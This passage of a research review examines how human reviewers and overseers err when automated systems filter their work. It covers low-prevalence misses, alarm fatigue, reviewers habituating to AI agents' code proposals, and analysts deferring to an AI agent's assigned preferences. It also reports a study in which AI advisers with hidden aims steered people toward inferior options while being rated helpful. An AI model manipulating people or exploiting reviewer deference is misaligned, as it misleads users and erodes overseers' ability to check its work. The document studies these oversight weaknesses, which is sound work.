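Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell faulty claims from sound ones and how much evidence the reviewer wants before calling a claim faulty. It assumes that each claim arouses some degree of suspicion, which follows a bell curve for sound claims and a similar curve further up the scale for faulty ones. The distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer tells the two kinds of claim apart. The reviewer calls a claim faulty when suspicion exceeds a certain level, called the criterion. A higher criterion means fewer false alarms and more misses but leaves d′ unchanged.

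Researchers can calculate d′ from the share of faulty claims the reviewer catches (the hit rate) and the share of sound claims the reviewer wrongly faults (the false-alarm rate). The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion halfway between the peaks catches 84 per cent of faulty claims and wrongly faults 16 per cent of sound ones. If the criterion moves up by one standard deviation, d′ stays at 2, but the reviewer catches 50 per cent of faulty claims and wrongly faults 2 per cent of sound ones. A manager who counted only the misses would mistakenly think the reviewer had become much worse at telling faulty claims from sound ones.

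The criterion that produces the fewest mistakes depends on prevalence. At prevalence p, it lies d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′ above the peak for sound claims. The table shows the result for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

| Claims the reviewer reads | Prevalence | Faulty claims caught | Sound claims wrongly faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 30% | 72% | 8% |
| All | 0.4% | 4% | 0.01% |
| Cleared | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0004% |

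An auditor of cleared claims who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would pass nearly all of them, because most of the suspicious-looking ones are sound. The office would want a lower criterion for flagging claims, since missing a faulty claim is usually worse than rechecking a good one. But even if one miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the best criterion catches only 44 per cent of the faulty claims among those cleared.

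### Missing what is rare

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for targets on a screen. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Older experiments on vigilance had also found that people overlook rare signals, but those signals were brief. A screening image stays in view until the reader decides to move on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

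In a later experiment by Wolfe's group, people searched simulated baggage X-rays for guns and knives, and missed a far larger share of them when 2 per cent of bags contained one than when 50 per cent did. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, report that this was mainly a criterion shift. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

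How often people miss a target depends on how common that kind of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in baggage. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may be due to differences in how easy they were to see. Still, a reviewer of escalated claims might be alert to fraud in general and overlook a kind of fraud that turns up once a year.

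Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary workload of a practice with 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50 per cent.

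The practice missed 30 per cent of the cancers in its daily work, and the six readers missed 12 per cent in the laboratory. False alarms were more common in the laboratory, at 27 per cent compared with 20 per cent in daily work, though that difference could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

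These rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in daily work and 1.8 in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, the difference in d′ could be due to chance, so a criterion shift may explain most of the difference in misses. Evans and colleagues discuss an earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues that also suggests a criterion shift. In that study, prevalence changed readers' confidence ratings but not how well they separated cancers from healthy cases.

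The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, since no patient's treatment depended on the answers given in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to explain why the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, because people should try harder with real patients.

The office's auditors have to look for this sort of rare problem. If they miss 30 per cent of the faulty claims they read, the office will estimate, on average, that 69 of the cleared claims are faulty, rather than 99.

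Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to answering "no" and respond too quickly. Participants who could correct their last answer caught many of their mistakes. Lyu and colleagues note that hasty key presses have not held up as a general explanation. Wolfe and a colleague proposed that people require more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. In tests with moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* found that stopping early was not the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people at prevalences of 10 and 50 per cent and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

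An office choosing a remedy needs to know the cause, because a second look would help with hasty answers but do little about a high criterion for reporting a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven changes Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms.

### When the category itself moves

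In some experiments, people have reacted to rarity in the opposite way. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 per cent, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50 per cent did not change how they judged the dots.

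The effect still appeared when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent or offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent. It also appeared in a task closer to a reviewer's work, in which participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

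When a reviewer moves from reading all claims to reading only escalated ones, the share of faulty claims they see rises rather than falls. Levari and colleagues also tested a rise in a study of 22 students, increasing the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 per cent for some of them. Those students became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. By analogy, a reviewer who spends months on blatant fraud might stop seeing a slightly padded repair bill as faulty.

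Lyu, Levari and colleagues found that feedback can determine which effect appears. In an online experiment, 51 people judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer and 600 without. Both times, the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 per cent after the first 200. People then called fewer ambiguous dots blue when they got feedback, as in the search experiments, and more when they didn't. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others, measured by d′, hardly changed in either condition.

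To explain this, Lyu and colleagues propose that people without feedback can track only their own answers. When they notice they are saying "yes" less often, they suspect they have become too strict and relax their criterion. People with feedback can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become stricter.

This pattern has exceptions. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, the category widened only for people who started with the part without feedback. Those who started with feedback kept the stricter criterion they had learned there. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint matching in which rarity made people stricter when they got feedback and had no effect when they didn't.

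Other researchers have questioned how general the widening is. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats psychology experiments, tested a version in which women judged whether bodies in pictures were overweight. The original experiment, with 419 women, had found that seeing more thin bodies made them more likely to call ambiguous ones overweight. The replication, with 201 women, found no significant effect. This result is weak evidence against the widening, because the design included few pictures of the body sizes that women found most ambiguous. In a reply to Transparent Replications (2024), the original researchers agreed that a better design would include more of them.

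Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point out that the widening seems to occur when people judge women's bodies but not men's, which is odd if it comes from a general feature of perception. They also trained a simple neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare, and the network favoured the common category instead of widening the rare one. But the network learned from correct answers, so it is more like a person who gets feedback.

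Albrecht and Spektor also describe later work by Levari, in which the widening shrank or disappeared when the remaining examples of the rare category became more extreme. This suggests that people judge a case partly by where it falls in the range they have recently seen. A few extreme frauds might then affect a reviewer's standards as much as many ordinary ones. The original 2018 experiments still need more independent tests, and FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* is a call for researchers to repeat them.

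### Two predictions for the claims office

The table applies these findings to reviewers who used to read all claims. Its prediction for rising prevalence with feedback is an extrapolation, because Lyu and colleagues tested only falling prevalence.

| New work | Change in prevalence | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only escalated claims | 0.4% to 30% | Calls more borderline claims faulty | Calls fewer borderline claims faulty |
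| Only audits of cleared claims | 0.4% to 0.1% | Calls fewer borderline claims faulty | Calls more borderline claims faulty |

Reviewers of escalated cases often get little feedback, because the system treats their answer as the right one. The feedback they do get may be lopsided, since customers may appeal when reviewers refuse a valid claim but will probably keep quiet when reviewers pay a faulty one. Reviewers who hear only about their false alarms have a reason to call fewer claims faulty. Laboratory results for people without feedback also suggest that these reviewers would let more borderline faults through, but radiologists in a similar position have instead flagged more borderline cases.

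### Mammograms at one cancer to one healthy case

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 old screening mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists shared the reading without being told the proportion of cancers. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either flagged it, two of them discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. At least six weeks later they repeated the exercise with an AI system that scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. The table compares their decisions with the hospital's original screening decisions, and the last column shows d′ calculated from the formula.

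| Who read the mammograms | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women not recalled | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |

The study radiologists found more cancers but also recalled a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the set and unintentionally lowered their criterion. The students who saw more and more blue dots reacted differently, perhaps because radiologists have a firm idea of what an obvious cancer looks like and can tell from a run of obvious cancers that the prevalence is high. The students had no agreed standard for "blue". Experienced claims reviewers are probably more like the radiologists when a fault is clear from the documents, and more like the students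 when it is a matter of degree.

A lower criterion can't fully explain the results, because the ability to discriminate, as measured by d′, also fell a great deal. If d′ had stayed at 2.4, recalling 81 per cent of the cancers would have reduced the share of healthy women correctly passed from 98 to about 94 per cent. The actual share fell to 67 per cent.

This has good explanations unrelated to prevalence. The study radiologists were different people from the original ones, and they didn't have the women's earlier mammograms, biopsy history or reported symptoms. The comparison also favours the original radiologists, since doctors diagnosed many of these cancers because those radiologists had recalled the women. In other kinds of review, a reviewer who receives an escalated claim without the customer's history may likewise do worse, however much practice they have had.

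The AI moved the radiologists' decisions back towards those of ordinary screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had set its threshold to match the false-alarm rate of an average radiologist at normal prevalence. When the readers could see its scores, one changed 21 per cent of positive readings to negative, and the other changed 41 per cent. Between 31 and 38 per cent of these changes were wrong, and they were most common when the signs of cancer were subtle. With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. The average combined time for both readings fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

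The higher d′ with AI suggests that the AI gave readers useful information as well as making them stricter. But they always read the mammograms without AI first, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the same images again.

A prevalence of 50 per cent is also far higher than most screening software would produce. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, modelled the use of an AI system to remove low-risk cases from 114,229 American screening mammograms. Removing 75 per cent of them would raise the prevalence of cancer among the rest from 0.76 per cent to only 2.2 per cent. Radiologists might still notice the difference, but it is unlikely to make them start recalling a third of healthy women.

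### Losing sight of normal

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) express the worry about untypical cases most clearly in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They consider whether British hospitals could let AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. They argue that regularly seeing normal images helps radiologists stay confident about calling an image normal. Radiologists who saw only abnormal images might gradually change their threshold, and their work would also be more tiring. They suggest giving radiologists a mixed list or some randomly chosen normal X-rays.

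Trainees might lose more, because they have not yet learned what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues write that some people consider it harder to identify a normal image with confidence than to find disease. They propose collections of normal images for teaching, or having trainees write a second report on X-rays that the AI has called normal.

The experiments by Lyu and colleagues weakly support the idea that the mix of cases people learn from affects their later judgments. After a session with feedback in which targets had become rare, people carried their strict criterion into the next session, even though it began with targets in half the trials. Someone who learned from mostly abnormal X-rays might likewise be too ready to call the next one abnormal. But sessions of 600 quick judgments about dots or shapes are a poor guide to years of medical training, and the participants' ability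 to discriminate had hardly changed.

The number of normal images that would disappear depends on the software. Nash and colleagues report that systems set to catch over 99 per cent of abnormal X-rays correctly cleared only 28 to 67 per cent of normal ones, so at least a third of normal X-rays would still go to a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of such systems and gives counts for five of them that show how much the case mix would change.

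| X-rays studied | Abnormal among all | Cleared by AI | Abnormal among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 5% |
| Health checks, South Korea | 11% | 43% | 19% |
| Hospital patients, Netherlands | 13% | 53% | 26% |
| Several sites, India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Preventive checks, Russia | 45% | 55% | 100% |

In the first three rows, most of the X-rays left for radiologists would still be normal, so the concern that they would see only abnormal ones doesn't apply. In the last two rows, they would see almost no normal X-rays. Vasilev and colleagues calculated most of the counts from published accuracy rates, so the figures near 100 per cent may partly reflect rounding. The Indian system also cleared a third of the abnormal X-rays, which would be a more urgent problem than a shift in radiologists' sense of what is normal.

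### Simulations that hold the reader constant

Studies that estimate how much work AI could save have often not considered whether readers' judgment changes with the mix of cases. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, took about 2,650 mammograms that 101 radiologists had already read in earlier studies. They gave every mammogram with a low AI score the lowest suspicion rating and left the radiologists' other ratings unchanged. With the AI threshold in the middle of its range, this reduced the reading workload by 47 per cent and excluded 7 per cent of the cancers, while the radiologists' overall accuracy barely changed.

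The calculation assumes that radiologists read the remaining mammograms exactly as before. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a higher prevalence might help radiologists find more cancers. Their data couldn't have shown the effect of moving from ordinary screening to a higher prevalence, because about a quarter of the mammograms already contained cancer when the radiologists first read them.

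Bernstein and colleagues allowed for radiologists finding more cancers when prevalence rises, but had to guess how many more. When their simulated AI removed 75 per cent of the mammograms, it removed 223 of the 864 cancers. Radiologists had missed 82 of those in ordinary practice, so the extra loss was 141. The remaining mammograms included 66 cancers that radiologists had also missed. If the higher prevalence helped them find 10 per cent of these, the net loss would be 134 cancers, and if it helped them find 70 per cent, the loss would be 95. With a more cautious threshold that removed 36 per cent of the mammograms, finding 30 per cent of the previously missed cancers would cancel out the loss.

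Bernstein and colleagues stress that the true percentage is unknown, and that radiologists might also recall more healthy women. They recommend having several radiologists read the same images without AI and then with AI at different thresholds. Like the Karolinska study, this would measure how readers respond to a new case mix in the short term. Nash and colleagues are concerned about what happens after months or years with few normal images, but they offer no test of this.

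Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A suitable study would compare radiologists who had spent a year reading only the X-rays the AI left for them with colleagues who had read everything. Both groups would read the same test set, with normal X-rays in their usual proportion, and the study would report misses and false alarms. It couldn't yet be done in Britain, where the law requires a person to sign every report. The Russian programme in the table would be a better place to start, because it ran on live X-rays and, if its figures are right, left radiologists with no normal ones.

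## Alarm fatigue and habitual approval

Overseers can also review cases badly because the system sends them too many. Nurses, plant operators, and programmers who approve an AI agent's work all get alerts or requests that mostly need no action, so they may respond more slowly or stop looking closely. A system that learned which cases to stop escalating would then help its overseers. Alarm fatigue may also spread from one type of alert to another, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of software that warns doctors about allergies. Useless allergy warnings could then weaken a doctor's response to a useful warning about a dangerous drug combination.

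### What fewer alarms cost

Making a monitor less sensitive reduces alarms, including some that matter. Suppose the monitors on a hospital ward pick up 10,000 unusual readings a month, 50 of which are emergencies. They rate how serious each reading looks, and these ratings separate emergencies from harmless readings with a d′ of 2. An alarm sounds when the rating passes a set level. Raising that level, like lowering an escalation threshold, means fewer cases reach a person.

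In the last column of the table, nurses are assumed to respond in time to half of the real alarms at the lowest level. The column shows what share they would have to respond to in time at the other levels to deal with as many emergencies.

| Alarm level, in standard deviations above the typical harmless reading | Alarms a month | Emergencies signalled | Emergencies missed | Harmless alarms per real one | Timely responses needed |
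|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,117 | 47 | 3 | 66 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 1,621 | 42 | 8 | 38 | 55% |
| 1.5 | 699 | 35 | 15 | 19 | 67% |
| 2.0 | 251 | 25 | 25 | 9 | 93% |

Roughly halving the number of alarms is worthwhile if nurses then respond in time to 55 per cent of real alarms instead of 50. Cutting the number by 92 per cent is worthwhile only if they then respond in time to almost all real alarms. The right number of alarms therefore depends on how much nurses' attention improves when alarms become rarer.

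Learning can reduce this trade-off. If the monitor's d′ rose from 2 to 3, it could signal the same 47 emergencies with about 700 alarms instead of 3,117. But the feedback would again be one-sided, because it would come mostly from alarms that nurses answered.

### Alarms in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors at the 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. About 380,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two beds would hear one about every four minutes.

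Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against other signals, such as blood pressure, and found that 88.8 per cent were false. Even true alarms often needed no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

The hospital had caused some of the noise by changing the alarms for atrial fibrillation and several other conditions from silent messages to sounds. Other false alarms occurred when heartbeats were too weak for the monitor to count in one electrical lead, though they were clear in another. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use all the available leads, which would improve their d′ rather than just make them less sensitive.

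These figures count the alarms staff heard but don't measure how staff responded. But Drew and colleagues mention a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

Christopher Bonafide, a doctor at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and colleagues filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours to measure their responses to alarms. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, according to *Study* in Becker's Hospital Review. Nurses therefore heard about 21 alarms an hour, with one needing action about every 11 hours. Their median response time, after statistical adjustment, was 10.4 minutes.

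HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. Bonafide and colleagues concluded that nurses use rules of thumb to judge which alarms might be life-threatening. Many of the slow responses may therefore have reflected good judgment about which alarms could wait, since running to every alarm would have left nurses little time for anything else.

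Response times also rose by 15 per cent with each hour of a nurse's shift. If that increase compounds, a nurse takes about three times as long to respond after eight hours. Tiredness could explain this just as well as repeated alarms. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that long-term exposure to useless alarms may matter more than short-term exposure. If so, nurses' attention might take months to recover after a ward becomes quieter.

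### Warnings that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, but doctors usually prescribe the drugs anyway. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2 per cent of 7,098 warnings in 2020.

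A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors have stopped reading the warnings. In Medina, the most common reason they gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 per cent), and the next was that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27 per cent). If those reasons were sincere, over half of the overrides followed the advice in some way. But the doctors may have picked whichever reason let them continue fastest, and we can't tell from the records whether they did.

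Trends in override rates are just as ambiguous. Doctors at two large academic medical centres overrode 83.3 per cent of allergy warnings in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013, according to the review of allergy software. The doctors may have become less attentive, or the software may have produced more irrelevant warnings.

The teaching hospital could easily have removed many of its very severe warnings by writing a more precise rule for one combination of two kinds of blood thinner, which caused almost half of them. It would have been riskier for the software to learn from overrides alone and drop every kind of warning that doctors usually dismissed. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in 3.2 per cent of cases, and doctors accepted about four-fifths of those recommendations. If the reviewed cases were typical, about 1,100 of the nearly 34,000 overrides would have led to a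 recommendation. Software that treated every override as proof of a useless warning would learn to suppress the warnings in those cases too.

### Too many alarms at once

In an emergency, a control room may get more alarms in a few minutes than anyone can read, even if most are genuine. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated one at a refinery in Wales, where an explosion and fires occurred on 24 July 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* explains that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The excessive number of alarms made their response less effective, and their screens gave no overview of the process. Poor maintenance and a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed also contributed.

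Alarm fatigue need not have played any part in this, because even operators who had never heard a false alarm could have failed to find the important one in time. A filter trained on ordinary days to drop unimportant alarms might not have helped much either, because a plant in serious trouble can set off combinations of alarms that are rare on such days. The operators needed the most urgent alarms first and a summary of what was happening, much like the condensed reports Taylor wanted for managers.

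### Approving code from AI agents

Requests for approval raise the related problem of habituation. Programming agents now propose changes to software, and a person often decides whether to accept them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months in 2025. The table compares the tenth of reviews made when reviewers had the least experience with agents' proposals with the tenth made when they had the most.

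| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. When Yu and colleagues instead split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. This smaller rise is a better guide to how a typical reviewer changed, because it compares each person with themselves. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest didn't change.

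Several checks suggest that this was more than general leniency. In projects where people reviewed both kinds of proposal, they approved 31 per cent of agents' proposals and 38 per cent of people's in January. By June, the approval rate for agents' proposals was about ten percentage points higher than for people's. The typical size of agents' proposals stayed the same, so shorter proposals don't explain the change. In a statistical model of each reviewer, experience predicted approval better than the date did.

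Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern best, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. In their view, reviewers who had good reason to trust the code more would have approved more of it while inspecting it as carefully as before.

But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code. Reviewers have to explain a rejection but may have nothing to add when they approve. If the agents' code had improved, reviewers who read every line would also have approved more and commented less. Yu and colleagues could not rule out this explanation, because they had no direct measure of code quality and the agents received updates during the study. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents.

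The fall in approvals of people's own code could have a similar cause. If programmers gave agents the easier tasks and kept the harder ones, their own proposals would have become harder to approve, even with reviewers applying the same standards.

Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 in their later ones. This includes the time a proposal spent waiting, so the increase doesn't mean they read more carefully. Yu and colleagues suspect that work was piling up. To help distinguish habituation from justified trust, researchers could count the faults that later appear in approved code, or add known faults to some proposals and check whether experienced reviewers still catch them.

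Even in the latest tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the proposals. Step-by-step permission requests may be easier to approve without careful review. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests, and offers a mode in which the agent presents its whole plan for approval before it starts. This reduces the number of decisions, but users can still approve a plan they have only skimmed.

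### Analysts who took the agent's side

People can read an AI system's proposal carefully and still agree with it because of how the system presents it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomized trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic announced in October in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and each then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

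The task included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, an analyst could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent made an honest case for its option. It had instructions to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

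The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The influence on the final recommendation was weaker, at 17 points, and could be due to chance (p = 0.069), but the earlier choices could affect the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

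Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking reviewers whether they decided independently is therefore a poor check.

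The trial doesn't show that the analysts made mistakes, since both options were defensible. Accepting a reasonable suggestion can be a sensible way to save time. According to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026), 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The trial was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started.

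AI advisers can also sway people towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and their advice raised the odds that people preferred such an option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 79 to 87 per cent of people still called these advisers helpful, so an operator who relied on user ratings would have had little warning.

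### What an approval teaches the system

When a system learns from the people who oversee it, a reviewer may agree with it partly because the system influenced the reviewer's choice. If Anthropic's agent had treated the analysts' choices as correct answers, it would have scored its own accuracy at 86 per cent. It would have got the same score if it had preferred the opposite answers.

A simple model shows how much information this loses. Suppose each claim at the insurance office has two possible decisions, and the system's provisional decision and reviewers who judge independently are each right 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose reviewers see the system's decision first and simply accept it in 72 per cent of cases. The 72 per cent figure matches the trial, because if participants follow the agent in 72 per cent of choices and split evenly on the other 28 per cent, they choose the agent's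 option 86 per cent of the time.

| | Reviewer judges independently | Reviewer sees the system's decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the system is right | 80% | 94% |
| Agrees when the system is wrong | 20% | 78% |
| Agrees overall | 68% | 91% |

In this model, an independent reviewer is four times as likely to agree when the system is right as when it is wrong. A reviewer who has seen the system's decision is only 1.2 times as likely, so about seven agreements from such reviewers provide as much evidence as one independent agreement. Their disagreements are still informative, but they disagree in only 22 per cent of the cases where the system is wrong, compared with 80 per cent for independent reviewers.

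An office that measured accuracy by how often reviewers agreed with the system would think the system was right 91 per cent of the time. It might then let the system decide more claims alone. The escalation rate would fall because reviewers had deferred to the system, not because the system had learned, and the one-sided feedback would hide any mistakes among the newly cleared claims.

The model probably exaggerates the problem in many cases. The analysts' choices had no right answer, and people will probably resist a suggestion more when the evidence contradicts it. T-Tech's operators, for example, accepted only about half of the messages its software suggested, and sometimes rejected acceptable ones. The effect is still a concern for systems such as ARIA, which shows compliance experts its own reflections and then learns from their answers.

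According to the Chinese report, the researchers proposed that the agent either present the strongest arguments on both sides or ask for the user's position first. Asking first would not be enough if the system learned only from the final answer, since many analysts switched sides after the agent disagreed. The insurance office could record both answers, use the final one to decide the claim, and have the system learn from the first. Its auditors also need to decide each cleared claim before they see what the system decided, or the audit will repeat some of the system's mistakes.

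### Whether attention recovers

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms, but few studies can show whether staff then respond better to the rest. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* includes an American study that adjusted the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15 per cent. This cut the alarms that needed no action by 43 per cent without making patients less safe, but it doesn't show that nurses paid more attention to the alarms that remained.

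*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how intensive care nurses responded to alarms before and after they began using a manual on managing them. The nurses responded effectively to 38.9 per cent of alarms before and 46.9 per cent after. A response counted as effective if a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it, and dealt with the cause or told a doctor.

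The nurses may have become more attentive, or the manual may have taught them what to do. The mix of alarms may also have changed. If more of the later alarms were genuine, and nurses had always been more likely to act on genuine ones, the rate of effective responses would have risen even if nurses treated each kind as before. In a smaller pilot, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, new settings and a training session weren't enough to reduce alarm fatigue, though the survey results came from only 24 nurses.

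Alarm fatigue may also keep staff from reducing the alarms that cause it. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, point out that nurses may fail to adjust alarms to individual patients because they are busy and already have alarm fatigue. This is a good reason to let software suggest the adjustments.

The strongest trial studied alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 hospital wards in Melbourne to reduce or eliminate these alarms, starting at different times over ten months. Earlier research had found that about half of such alarms were false. Hospital managers and clinicians agreed in advance to accept up to two extra falls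 per 1,000 days of patient care.

On the wards assigned to reduce alarms, the best estimate was 0.22 extra falls per 1,000 days, with an upper limit just below two. On the wards assigned to eliminate them, the estimate was 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not establish that eliminating alarms was acceptable. Many wards also didn't keep to their assignment. The wards meant to reduce alarms had some alarms but stayed below the 3 per cent target in only 22 of 45 monthly records, and the wards meant to eliminate them had none in 29 of 45.

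The trial therefore suggests that wards can cut these alarms without causing many more falls. Patients on the wards that eliminated alarms also reported that their sleep was disturbed less. But Pu and colleagues did not measure how quickly nurses responded to the remaining alarms, so the number of falls may have stayed the same because nurses became more attentive or because the eliminated alarms had never prevented many falls.

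The best evidence that attention can improve comes from Taobao, where workers served their other customers slightly better when an AI agent did some of the typing. But the agent relieved them of real work rather than false alarms. Removing harmless cases should also make real problems a larger share of what people see, which might reduce the misses caused by rarity. Fewer escalations could therefore plausibly improve attention to the rest, but none of these studies tests this directly.

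A direct test would randomly assign wards to more or fewer harmless alarms and keep the emergency alarms the same in every ward. Researchers could then film the responses, as Bonafide and colleagues did, and compare how quickly nurses reacted to the emergency alarms. Since only one alarm in 235 needed action in that study, the researchers would need thousands of hours of video or a set of staged emergencies.

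## Evidence that people lose skills when a system takes over routine work

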